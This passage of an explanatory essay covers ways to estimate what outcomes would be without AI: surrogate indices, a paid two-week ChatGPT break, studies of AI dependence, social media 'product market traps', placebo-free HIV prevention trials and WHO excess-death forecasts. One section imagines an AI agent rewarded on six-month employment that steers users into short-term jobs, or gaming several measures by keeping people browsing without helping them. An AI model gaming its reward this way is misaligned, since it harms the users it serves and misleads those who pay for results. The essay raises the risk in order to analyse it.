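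The test is encouraging, but a researcher without the nine-year result would not have known that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the index was still a third too low. The data used to learn the relationship also came from the same programme, state and period, which is about as favourable as conditions could be for the method.

Even there, the comparability assumption failed. Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could check both comparability and surrogacy directly. With six quarters of data, they found no sign that surrogacy was wrong, but people in Riverside had later employment rates about 1.1 points lower than similar people elsewhere, more than chance would explain. The prediction may still have been accurate because a difference that affects treated people and controls equally cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's. Without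 assuming comparability, the same data would be consistent with any effect between −7.6 and +19.4 points.

### Why the link may fail after AI arrives

To learn how first-year outcomes predict outcomes ten years later, researchers need data on people whose first year was at least ten years ago. In late 2026, the newest such data start in 2016, six years before ChatGPT's release. Data that start just after the release won't cover ten years until late 2032, and they will describe people who began with the AI of 2022.

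Suppose that, before AI, students whose grades were one point higher later earned $2,000 more a year. An agent that does students' homework raises their grades by one point but teaches them nothing. The index predicts a gain of $2,000 a year, but the true gain is zero. Surrogacy fails because students with the agent know less than other students with the same grades.

Comparability can fail as well. Once employers realise that most students have such agents, they may give grades less weight, and even a student who gets a higher grade unaided might then earn only $500 a year more. Galdin and Silbert found a similar change among freelancers, whose tailored proposals predicted successful work before language models spread but not afterwards.

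Old data can also make AI look less useful than it is. An agent that improves a person's pension choices might have no effect on their income or health in the first year, yet leave them much better off in retirement. An index built from first-year income and health would miss that benefit.

### When an agent's reward depends on the surrogate

Rewarding a surrogate measure gives the developer a reason to raise it by whatever means are easiest. Suppose a job-search agent is rewarded according to how many users have work after six months. In older data, each extra point of employment at six months went with an extra point after five years. The agent could match people with lasting jobs, which would raise both figures by 4 points. Or it could steer them into short-term jobs, which would raise employment by 10 points at six months, and so bring two and a half times the reward, but would not raise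 it at all after five years.

This can happen without any intention to cheat. If a developer trains the agent to increase six-month employment, training will reinforce whatever behaviour achieves that. The private agencies in the French experiment had a similar incentive, since six-month fixed-term contracts were the cheapest way to earn their fee.

Sigerson and colleagues describe the same danger on online platforms. Engagement after seven days may have predicted engagement after 60 days in past experiments, but that relationship would no longer hold if a team raised the seven-day figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days.

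Using several surrogates makes this harder. Athey and colleagues give the example of a misleading advertisement that attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Measuring time on the seller's website as well as clicks would expose some of the deception. But a capable agent rewarded on both measures could learn to raise both, for instance by keeping people browsing without helping them find anything they want.

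Finding out whether a surrogate still predicts the later outcome requires waiting for that outcome in at least some experiments. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are valuable, provided they resemble the ones in which the surrogate will be used. A developer paid on early results would therefore still need a holdout that lasts for years, and the agent would probably have changed by the time the results came in.

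## Paying ChatGPT users to stop for two weeks

Many users will stop using AI for two weeks if paid, though keeping people away from it for ten years may be impractical. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a preprint led from Stanford University, describes an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users that ran from May to July 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to give them up for one day. Participants could earn $40 a week for complying, which came to $80 for the first group and $5.71 for the second. Everyone could earn up to $22.25 more by answering surveys.

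Economists call this a deactivation experiment and had already used the method to study social media. It doesn't require anyone who has never used the product. Zhao and colleagues argue that as non-users grow scarce, experiments in which people start using AI will become harder to run and deactivation may become more necessary. In an interview for *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026), Zhao said that many earlier experiments had studied people starting to use AI, while her team wanted to know the effects of sustained use.

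The 14-day group is the holdout. The researchers asked the other group to stop for one day, hoping this would make the study's purpose harder to guess and keep dropout similar in the two groups.

A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. The researchers had to rely on participants' own reports for use of other companies' chatbots on a phone. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment that also switched off the AI summaries on search pages for its control group, which made search unlike what students normally use.

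### What changed in two weeks

The table shows how the 14-day group's outcomes changed relative to the one-day group's. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the longer break had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of the longer break (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.03 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.02 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.02 |
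| Number of social interactions a day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising a day | +0.13 | 0.08 |
| Time spent working a day | −0.05 | 0.58 |

The researchers found no significant effect on people's emotional state or on broader measures of well-being. They did not measure how much work people got done, so giving up AI could have hurt people's work even though their working hours did not clearly change.

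An effect of 0.10 standard deviations is small, enough to move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The researchers had planned the study to detect effects of 0.30 or more. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01. With that margin of error, only estimates beyond about 0.09 would have been statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, any significant result in the right direction would have overstated it by at least three quarters.

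The researchers also departed from their registered plan for the main analysis, though an analysis close to the original gave similar estimates. OpenAI helped pay the participants but, according to the researchers, had no role in the design or analysis.

The finding is interesting because few participants used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in their past conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. When the researchers asked the 14-day group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. In another 42%, participants reported little or no change.

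Two weeks after the experiment, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. It also reported a greater sense of competence and autonomy, neither of which had differed significantly between the groups at the end of the break. By this follow-up, both groups could use AI again, so these differences show a lasting effect of having taken a break, not the effect of being without AI.

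### Who agreed to stop

Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users. Of these, 2,895 said they would give up AI for $40 a week, and 1,250 met all the criteria and received an invitation. The 625 who took part were 8% of those screened. Some of the others used ChatGPT too little or preferred a different browser, so the 8% understates the share of regular users who would accept such an offer.

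Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about people who would need more than $40 to stop. METR's median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI. At that rate, someone earning $5,000 a month would want about $335 a week and would probably have declined. People who already wanted a break from ChatGPT had an extra reason to accept, and they may also benefit most from one.

Among participants who finished, 81% of the 14-day group kept to the full break, compared with 92% of the one-day group. If the other 19% of the 14-day group had carried on using AI as usual, the effect of a full break would be about −0.10 ÷ 0.81 = −0.12. The correction should be smaller, because the researchers counted even a single message as a violation. Any use that the extension missed and participants didn't report would make it larger.

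### How much could unequal dropout matter?

Of the people assigned to the 14-day break, 85.9% completed the survey at its end, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group. Unlike in METR's second study, the people without AI were more likely to finish, probably because they had more money at stake.

Even if the longer break had no effect, the 14-day group would look less lonely at the end if the $80 persuaded some sociable, busy people who would have quit for $5.71 to keep answering surveys. If the money instead kept lonely people in the study, the same comparison would hide a real benefit.

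Researchers can bound this error by trimming the group with more finishers. If the longer break caused nobody to drop out who would have finished in the one-day group, then about 74.3% of the 14-day group would have finished in either group, and another 11.6% finished only because of their assignment. These extra finishers make up 11.6 ÷ 85.9 = 13.5% of the 14-day group's finishers, or about 36 of 263 people.

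Nobody knows which 36 they are, but removing the 36 loneliest people gives the lowest average loneliness that the other 227 could have, and removing the 36 least lonely gives the highest. Comparing each average with the one-day group's average gives the bounds on the effect.

If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, removing 13.5% from one end shifts the average by about 0.25 standard deviations. An estimate of −0.10 is then compatible with any effect from −0.35 to +0.15, before allowing for chance. Adjusting for how lonely people were before the study narrows the range, because much of the variation in later scores already existed then. If the earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.8, the range is −0.25 to +0.05. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.92 for the range to exclude zero.

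These are worst cases, and the extra finishers are unlikely to be exactly the 36 loneliest people. Zhao and colleagues assume instead that people with missing answers resemble those who stayed, once they adjust for what they measured. They also used the answers people gave before dropping out, and they got similar results when they gave more weight to finishers who resembled the dropouts. Their estimate is a reasonable best guess, but dropout could explain an effect this small.

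Trimming also depends on the assumption that everyone who would have finished in the one-day group would have finished in the 14-day group. If some of these people left the 14-day group because they couldn't manage without AI, the bounds no longer hold.

### Stopping compared with never starting

The notation Y(0,p) does not distinguish between a person who has never used AI and one who has just stopped. Suppose someone would score 70 on a measure of welfare if she had never used AI. She scores 80 with it, but after a year of relying on it she would score only 60 without it. A deactivation experiment would find a benefit of 20 points, although adopting AI raised her score by only 10. The 20-point figure is the right one for deciding whether to cancel her subscription tomorrow, but a contract based on it would pay the developer for making her dependent.

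*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) compared losing AI with never having had it. In three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total, one group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems.

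| Experiment | Solved after losing AI | Solved by those who never had it | Skipped after losing AI | Skipped by those who never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference between the groups. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so the remaining controls were probably better at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the AI became available. The gap in correct answers was 6 points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically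 significant.

In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 89% for those who said they had not used the AI. People chose how to use it, so existing differences between them may partly explain these results.

The controls had also practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems by themselves, so the AI group may have missed practice rather than lost any skill. The missed practice still matters for the baseline, because a person who had never used AI would have had years of it. But the experiments lasted only about 15 minutes, tested people immediately, and did not penalise wrong or skipped answers. They can't show how months of AI use affect someone whose job depends on their work.

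Other evidence suggests the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, and a week later they still scored 3.9 points higher. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things. The few who had it do the work submitted better essays at first, but had no advantage when they wrote unaided a week later.

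People who stop using AI may do better or worse than if they had never started, depending on what they used it for. A deactivation experiment would understate AI's benefit to a student who learned from it, because she would keep some of that benefit during the break.

Evidence about longer use is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. According to the review, better-established research shows that automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose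 failures and decide what to do next.

### How long would a break have to last?

For a user on a break to resemble someone who had never used AI, the break would have to last until old habits fade and lost skills return. Research on other habits suggests that the time needed varies widely. Edgren, Baretta and Inauen (2024), in *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*, followed 194 people for 91 days as they tried to weaken a habit such as smoking or snacking. Where the researchers could estimate when a habit stopped weakening, it took between 1 and 65 days.

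In a later randomised trial with 313 people, *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2026), snacking habits weakened fastest in the first week of trying to break them. Two weeks might capture much of the change for some people. But the researchers warn that people can briefly change their behaviour while the habit stays intact. Among the ChatGPT users who shared their usage data after the experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they used ChatGPT, although the 14-day group reported using AI less.

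Zhao and colleagues' results give other reasons to doubt that 14 days is enough. The differences in daily social contact were still growing during the break, and loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. A longer break might have had larger effects, or smaller ones if people made a special effort to see friends because they knew the break would soon end.

Skills probably take longer to recover than habits take to fade. Suppose a worker produces 90 units a day with AI, would produce 75 if she had never used it, and produces 60 on the day she stops. If practice halves the 15-unit shortfall every 30 days, she averages about 62 units a day over a two-week break. The experiment would then measure a benefit of 28 units a day, although AI adds only 15 compared with never having used it. She would need about four months to come within one unit of 75, and few people would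 stay off AI that long for an experiment.

Some people have no earlier skill to recover. A programmer who learned the job with an AI agent would have to learn parts of it for the first time if she stopped using AI, and no practical break would be long enough to show how she would have turned out without it.

### When everyone else stops too

Like Facebook's ad-free users, the people who gave up ChatGPT lived among others who carried on as before. If their friends and colleagues had also stopped, more people would have come to them for help, which might have reduced loneliness further. Or their colleagues might have been too busy with their own work to answer questions. The experiment estimates the effect of stopping while others continue, so it can't show which of these would happen.

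In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tried to measure both baselines for social media. In the summer of 2023, they asked American college students who used TikTok and Instagram how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much the students would need if the researchers had also offered the other participating students at their university money to leave. Finally, they asked whether the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participating students deactivate their accounts, themselves included.

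The researchers define two measures of a product's value, which correspond to the individual effect and the total effect in the notation used here. The difference between them is the spillover. The figures are averages for users over four weeks.

| Quantity | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Individual effect, Y(1,p) − Y(0,p) | +$55 | +$47 |
| Value of staying when others have also had an offer to leave | +$39 | +$37 |
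| Total effect, Y(1,p) − Y(0,0) | −$24 | −$6 |
| Spillover, Y(0,p) − Y(0,0) | −$79 | −$53 |

The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit on their own but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product because being the only one without it is worse, even though they would prefer that nobody had it. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), they report that the average payment to have everyone quit rises to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram when non-users are included. Fear of missing out was the most common reason users gave for staying on a platform they wished were gone.

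The main objection is that the choice about everyone leaving was nearly hypothetical. The researchers said they would carry out the mass deactivation only if they recruited more than two-thirds of a university's students, but their recruitment panel covered about 7% of undergraduates at the average college in the sample. Participants nonetheless put the chance of the Instagram deactivation happening at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, which is some evidence that people didn't name large sums only because they never expected to pay. Stated choices can still be unreliable, as Meta's real offers to Facebook users showed.

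Selection is a problem here too, since only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The participants were also students on their summer break, when online contact may be worth more than during term.

Someone might pay to shut TikTok down because they dislike technology companies or because other people's scrolling annoys them. To check this, the researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps, and users placed a large positive value on keeping them. This makes general hostility to phones or to the questions themselves an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a particular dislike of social media.

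The study's two ways of asking also gave different results. In their choices about money, 60% of TikTok users placed a negative value on its existence, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. This may be partly because the money was for a four-week break, which is different from TikTok never having existed.

Researchers could ask AI users the same questions. If AI mostly helps students compete for the same grades, a student might want $100 to give it up for a month while her classmates keep it, but pay $20 to have the whole class give it up. Such answers would be most informative about small groups whose members know how they affect one another. Students can imagine a month on campus without Instagram because they know what their friends would do instead. They know much less about how wages, prices or medical care would differ if nobody had AI, so their valuations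 would be a poor guide to Y(0,0) for a whole society.

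## HIV prevention trials without a placebo group

Researchers can pay people to give up ChatGPT for two weeks because the break does them little harm, but going without a drug that prevents HIV can leave someone with a lifelong infection. Early trials of such drugs used a placebo group as the holdout, which was easier to justify when nobody knew of a drug that worked. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a daily pill, F/TDF, for prevention. *Comparing Approaches for Estimating Counterfactual HIV Incidence* (Gao, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pill cuts the risk of infection by over 90% when people take it as prescribed. International guidelines now recommend it, so giving people a placebo instead would expose them to infections that doctors know how to prevent.

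### Comparing a new drug with an old one

Researchers can give the control group an existing drug instead, but the trial shows only how the new drug compares with the old one. If 2% of each group become infected in a year, both drugs may have prevented most infections in a population at very high risk, or neither may have prevented any in a population at lower risk.

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that the new drug is not much worse than the old one. *Study design approaches for future active-controlled HIV prevention trials* (Donnell, Kansiime and colleagues, 2024) describes a common rule, under which the new drug must keep at least half of the old drug's benefit. Researchers usually measure that benefit using the low end of the estimates from earlier trials. If the low end is 60% of infections prevented, the new drug must prevent at least 30%. Of every 100 infections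 expected without either drug, 40 would still occur with the old drug and up to 70 with the new one, so the new drug's infection rate must be less than 1.75 times the old drug's.

This reasoning depends on the old drug working as well in the new trial as it did before, which statisticians call the constancy assumption. If participants rarely take their pills, the old drug prevents almost no infections, and a useless new drug could match it and pass the trial.

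Non-inferiority trials also must be very large, because few people become infected in either group. Suppose 3 in 100 untreated people become infected each year and both drugs prevent 80% of infections. By a standard approximation, a trial with a 90% chance of meeting the 1.75 limit needs roughly 22,000 person-years of follow-up (one person-year is one person followed for one year). A placebo trial of the same new drug would need fewer than 2,000.

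### Estimating the untreated rate from people at screening

PURPOSE 1 and PURPOSE 2 tested lenacapavir, an injection given every six months, without a placebo group. Gilead Sciences, which makes the drug, ran both trials. PURPOSE 1 recruited girls and women aged 16 to 25 in South Africa and Uganda. PURPOSE 2 recruited men, transgender people and non-binary people who have sex with male partners, at 92 sites in seven countries.

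Everyone who came for screening took an HIV test. People with HIV could not join the trial, but their blood samples helped the researchers estimate the background incidence, the rate of new infections among people not taking preventive drugs. The researchers used this estimate in place of a placebo group's infection rate.

The method uses a recency test, which separates new infections from old ones. In the months after infection, a person's antibodies bind to the virus more and more tightly. A common version of the test classifies an infection as recent if the antibodies still bind weakly and the blood contains more than 1,000 copies of the virus per millilitre. The virus count helps exclude people on treatment, whose antibodies can bind weakly even though their infection is old.

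Gao and Bannick (2021), in *Statistical Considerations for Cross-Sectional HIV Incidence Estimation Based on Recency Test*, compare two ways of turning the results into an infection rate. One assumes that the test never classes an old infection as recent. The other, developed by Kassanjee and colleagues in 2012, allows for such errors:

I = (R − fP) ÷ [N × (M − fT)]

Here, I is the number of new infections per person per year, R is the number of people with a recent infection, P is the number with any HIV infection, and N is the number without HIV. M is the average number of years that a new infection tests as recent. T is a cut-off, usually two years, after which a "recent" result counts as an error, and f is the share of old infections that produce this error.

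If f is zero, the formula becomes R ÷ (N × M). In PURPOSE 1, 8,094 people had a usable HIV test. Of these, 504 had HIV, including 92 with a recent infection. Infections test as recent for an average of 176 days, or 0.48 years, according to Gao and colleagues. The 7,590 people without HIV therefore represent about 3,660 person-years, so the rate is 2.5 infections per 100 person-years. The published estimate is 2.41, probably because the trial used slightly different values for the test. In PURPOSE 2, 378 of 4,634 people had HIV and 45 had a recent infection. The same calculation gives a rate of 2.2, and the published estimate is 2.37.

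### What the trials found

The table gives infection rates per 100 person-years, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. F/TAF is a newer version of the daily pill. The ratios without intervals are one published rate divided by another.

| Group | People | Infections | Infection rate | Ratio to background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PURPOSE 1, background | 8,094 | estimated | 2.41 (1.82–3.19) | 1 |
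| PURPOSE 1, lenacapavir | 2,134 | 0 | 0 (0–0.19) | 0.00 (0.00–0.04) |
| PURPOSE 1, F/TAF | 2,136 | 39 | 2.02 (1.44–2.76) | 0.84 (0.55–1.28) |
| PURPOSE 1, F/TDF | 1,068 | 16 | 1.69 (0.96–2.74) | 0.70 |
| PURPOSE 2, background | 4,634 | estimated | 2.37 (1.65–3.42) | 1 |
| PURPOSE 2, lenacapavir | 2,179 | 2 | 0.10 (0.01–0.37) | 0.04 (0.01–0.18) |
| PURPOSE 2, F/TDF | 1,086 | 9 | 0.93 (0.43–1.77) | 0.39 |

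People on lenacapavir also had far fewer HIV infections than those on F/TDF, with none in PURPOSE 1 and an 89% lower rate per person-year in PURPOSE 2. Participants were randomly assigned to the two drugs, so this comparison doesn't depend on the background estimate.

The background estimate was useful for interpreting the comparison between the two pills in PURPOSE 1. The trial found no clear difference between them, with infections 1.20 times as frequent with F/TAF as with F/TDF (0.67 to 2.14). Infections with F/TAF were also not clearly rarer than the estimated background rate. Without that estimate, a reader might have concluded that both pills worked. Most participants rarely took their pills. Parienti (2025), in *Background HIV Incidence in PURPOSE 1 and 2 PrEP Trials*, calculates that people in the pill groups took fewer than two doses a week for about 70% of the follow-up time.

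### Do people at screening resemble an untreated group?

The people screened must have the same risk of infection as those who later enrol. In both trials the two groups had similar measured characteristics, but volunteers may include too few people with recent infections, because someone who tested positive last month has less reason to join a prevention trial than someone who tested negative. The PURPOSE researchers therefore excluded anyone who had taken an HIV test in the previous three months. *Estimating HIV Cross-sectional Incidence Using Recency Tests from a Non-representative Sample* (2024) analyses this type of rule.

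The rule probably does not remove the whole bias, because infections test as recent for about six months on average. Someone who was infected five months ago and tested positive four months ago would still stay away from the trial. About 80% of PURPOSE 1 participants had taken an HIV test before, and roughly half of those had tested within the previous seven months. The background estimate may therefore be too low.

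Risk must also stay the same after people enrol. *Sample Size Calculation for Active-Arm Trial with Counterfactual Incidence* (2020) calls this the design's strongest assumption and likens the method to comparing people before and after they start a drug. PURPOSE participants received condoms and regular counselling, which could have lowered their risk. Chlamydia, gonorrhoea and trichomonas infections remained common in all three PURPOSE 1 groups, at about 50 per 100 person-years, so many participants were still having unprotected sex, though their risk may have changed somewhat.

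Even if enrolment alone had halved the risk of infection, about 23 people in each trial's lenacapavir group would have become infected without the drug. None did in one trial, and two did in the other. The F/TAF result depends much more on the background rate, because halving that rate would turn an apparent 16% reduction in infections into a 68% increase.

Uncertainty about the recency test has a similar effect. Gao and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 132 to 226 days for the average time that an infection tests as recent. In the simplified calculation for PURPOSE 1, those limits give background rates of 3.4 and 2.0, which would mean that F/TAF prevented 40% of infections or none, respectively. False "recent" results matter more where old infections greatly outnumber new ones. If 5% of old infections tested as recent, the calculated rate would fall from 2.5 to 2.3 in PURPOSE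 1, but from 2.2 to 1.6 in PURPOSE 2.

### Checking the estimate against observed infections

Gao and colleagues compared HIV infection rates estimated from recency tests with rates observed during follow-up in Lima, Peru. In one study, recency testing at screening gave an estimate of 10.4 infections per 100 person-years (7.5 to 14.2). Researchers then followed 1,912 of the uninfected people, who had no access to preventive drugs, and observed a rate of 10.9 (9.6 to 12.4).

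The estimates were much less accurate when Gao and colleagues used one study's data to estimate the rate in another. The observed rate was 5.6 among participants in a trial of an antibody treatment in the same city, but data from the first study gave estimates of 11.4 and 12.3, even after the researchers weighted the data to match the participants' recorded characteristics. People who join clinical trials may be at lower risk in ways that researchers do not record. This is a strong reason to measure the baseline among the same people who will receive the treatment. Gilead was the main funder of the analysis and employed one of the researchers.

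Parienti compared the PURPOSE background estimates with infection rates among people in the pill groups who took fewer than two doses a week and so had almost no protection. Their modelled infection rate was 2.57 in PURPOSE 1, close to the background estimate of 2.41. In PURPOSE 2 it was 3.38, with a wide interval (1.51 to 5.85), compared with a background estimate of 2.37. People who skip their pills may also take more risks in other ways, so their infection rate may be higher than that of a true untreated group.

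Parienti argues that a background estimate that is too low is acceptable, and may even be preferable, because a drug that does better than a low estimate would do better still against the true rate. That is sensible when a regulator is deciding whether a drug works, but less helpful for setting a payment. Suppose a contract paid Gilead for each infection prevented in PURPOSE 2, using the published background rate of 2.37. If the true untreated rate were 3.38, the contract would pay about 30% too little.

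### Regulators and other ways to estimate a placebo rate

Regulators helped develop the PURPOSE design, along with academic researchers and drug companies. The FDA has since approved lenacapavir for prevention, as *FDA-Approved HIV-1 Capsid Inhibition With Lenacapavir* recounts. The US guidance for doctors, *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (2025), treats the background rate as the rate with no preventive drug. But because lenacapavir also beat F/TDF in a randomised comparison, its approval doesn't show that regulators would accept a background estimate alone. Donnell and colleagues recommend keeping a randomised group on an established drug, partly because an ineffective new drug would do visibly worse than an effective one.

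Researchers have discussed five other ways to estimate a drug's effect compared with taking no drug. One is to follow future participants while the trial is being prepared and count their infections. Researchers tried this in PrEPVacc, a trial in three African countries. Kansiime, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in estimating the counterfactual placebo HIV incidence rate*, describe their attempts to use data from that period to model the infection rate a placebo group would have had. The method becomes less useful if people start taking preventive drugs before the trial begins.

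Researchers can also use placebo groups from other trials. *Counterfactual estimation of efficacy against placebo for novel PrEP agents* did this for cabotegravir, another injection, using three trials that ran at about the same time. The researchers weighted the data to match participants' countries and risk factors, but Donnell and colleagues point out that only age and sexually transmitted infections at entry had been recorded in the same way in every trial.

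Another proposal predicts HIV infections from rectal gonorrhoea, which spreads through similar behaviour but which HIV drugs do not prevent. Gao and colleagues use a formula from earlier research on men who have sex with men:

HIV rate = 1.82 + 0.222 × gonorrhoea rate

In the Lima antibody trial, the gonorrhoea rate was 18.5 per 100 person-years, which predicts an HIV rate of 5.9. The observed rate was 5.6. Donnell and colleagues report that the FDA has endorsed this approach in guidance to companies. But HIV and gonorrhoea rates diverged at English clinics between 2011 and 2018, probably because more people with HIV were receiving treatment that stopped them from infecting others. A formula based on older data would then predict too many HIV infections.

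The last two proposals use blood measurements to estimate how well the control group's treatment worked. Researchers can measure drug levels for pills or immune responses for vaccines, and combine them with results from earlier placebo trials. Both methods assume that a given level still provides the same protection as it did in those trials.

### When prevention becomes common

All these methods become harder to use as preventive drugs spread. Researchers can limit screening to people who aren't taking the drugs, as in the PURPOSE trials, but such people become scarcer and less typical. Long-acting injections add to the difficulty because someone who stops them may keep some protection for months.

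Untreated people are also safer when others are protected, because they are less likely to meet a partner who can infect them. The background rate is therefore an individual baseline, Y(0,p), which excludes infections that other people's protection has already prevented. If this spillover cut the background rate from 2.4 to 1.2, a drug that blocked 96% of infections would appear to prevent half as many as before, even though it was just as effective.

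A lower infection rate is also harder to measure. Researchers screening people for PURPOSE 1 found 92 recent infections alongside 7,590 uninfected people. At a rate of 0.5 infections per 100 person-years, they would have to screen a group with about 38,000 uninfected people to find as many recent infections.

Both trials ended their blinded comparisons early, in 2024, because lenacapavir had worked so well, and then offered the drug to all participants. According to *Abstracts From AIDS 2026, the 26th International AIDS Conference* (2026), nobody taking lenacapavir in PURPOSE 1 became infected during the next 52 weeks, when the trial no longer had a randomised group without the drug.

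### Measuring people just before they get an AI agent

The same idea could provide a baseline for AI. A company could record the income, health and satisfaction of every new customer just before they first use its agent. It could then compare this month's new customers with people who started a year ago, measuring both groups in the same month so that it would not mistake a recession or a rise in prices for an effect of the agent. Nobody would have to go without AI for the study, so researchers would avoid the refusals that METR encountered.

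The comparison works only if people who start now resemble those who started earlier, and they probably won't. Programmers, for example, have adopted AI far more readily than janitors. Suppose an agent adds $200 a month to everyone's income, and without it last year's adopters would earn $4,000 and this year's $3,000. Last year's adopters now earn $4,200, compared with $3,000 for this year's adopters before they start, so the agent appears to add $1,200. Late adopters may also have waited because they had less to gain, in which case their results would understate what AI does for early adopters.

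People may also seek out an agent at an unusual time. Someone who has just lost a $4,000-a-month job might sign up for a job-search agent while earning nothing. If she would have found similar work within six months anyway, a contract that counted all her later income as improvement would pay the agent's developer for income she would have earned without the agent. A company could avoid this problem by making a random half of new customers wait a few weeks, but this would measure the agent's effect only over those weeks.

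Even a perfect match between early and late adopters would give only the individual baseline. For example, a job-seeker about to get her first agent already competes with applicants who have one.

Many new customers will also have used other AI. The PURPOSE researchers excluded people who had taken preventive drugs in the previous three months, and a similar rule for AI would exclude most American adults today. If nearly everyone eventually has an agent, most people about to get their first one will be children, and researchers will learn little from their lives before then about how a 50-year-old would fare without AI.

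## Excess deaths in the pandemic: a baseline forecast from the past

Once everyone has an AI agent, researchers can no longer study people who are about to get their first. They can still take records from before AI spread, project them forward and compare the projection with what happened. The projection is a forecast-based counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI that needs no control group.

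Statisticians used this method to estimate deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. No country could serve as an untreated control, because even those with few infections closed their borders or postponed medical care. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated excess deaths, which are deaths from all causes minus the number expected without a pandemic. *The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) put the worldwide total for 2020 and 2021 at 14.83 million (13.23 to 16.58 million). Countries had reported 5.42 million deaths from the disease.

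Excess deaths measure a total effect. They count people who died of the virus or because hospitals were full, minus those who survived because there was less traffic or influenza. The total therefore can't separate the harm done by the virus from the effects of lockdowns.

### How the WHO forecast expected deaths

Knutson, Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Global and Country-Specific Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, describe the calculation. For 100 countries with monthly records, usually from 2015 to 2019, they fitted this equation and extended it through 2020 and 2021:

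log(expected deaths) = yearly trend + seasonal pattern

The yearly trend was a spline, a flexible curve fitted to the data. The other 94 countries had only annual death totals, usually from 2000 to 2019. The researchers projected those totals and divided them into months, using the relationship between temperature and deaths in countries with monthly records.

For almost half of all countries, the researchers also had to estimate how many people had actually died. Germany and Sweden have complete records, so the uncertainty in their totals comes from the expected deaths. The researchers revised both totals soon after publication. The table gives their estimates for 2020 and 2021, with 95% intervals in brackets.

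| Country | Original excess deaths | Revised excess deaths | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 195,000 (161,000–229,000) | 122,000 (101,000–143,000) | −37% |
| Sweden | 11,300 (9,900–12,700) | 13,400 (11,700–15,200) | +19% |

The WHO scaled up Germany's death counts for 2016 to 2018 because it thought some deaths had gone unregistered, but it did not scale up the 2019 count, which created a false dip that year. The spline followed the dip, so expected deaths were too low and excess deaths too high. For Sweden, the WHO unnecessarily raised the 2019 count and applied the same adjustment to 2020 and 2021.

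Because the researchers both removed these adjustments and replaced the spline with a straight line, the table doesn't isolate the effect of the projection method. With unadjusted data, the spline and the straight line gave similar results in both countries, so the German error would not have arisen without the false dip. The spline probably made the error worse. An expert told the Science Media Center that the WHO's model sometimes gave too much weight to 2019 and too little to medium-term trends.

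Germany's original and revised intervals do not overlap. The original interval allowed for uncertainty about where the curve lay, but not for faulty data or the wrong kind of curve. The researchers found the mistake after outsiders questioned the German figure. "Almost straight away, we realized there was a problem," said Jon Wakefield, who led the modelling, according to the University of Washington.

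The revision lowered the estimate of Germany's excess deaths by 73,000. That is less than 4% of the roughly two million deaths Germany recorded in those two years, but more than a third of the original estimate. In Peru, deaths were 97% higher than expected, and if the baseline had been 4% too low, the true increase would still have been 89%.

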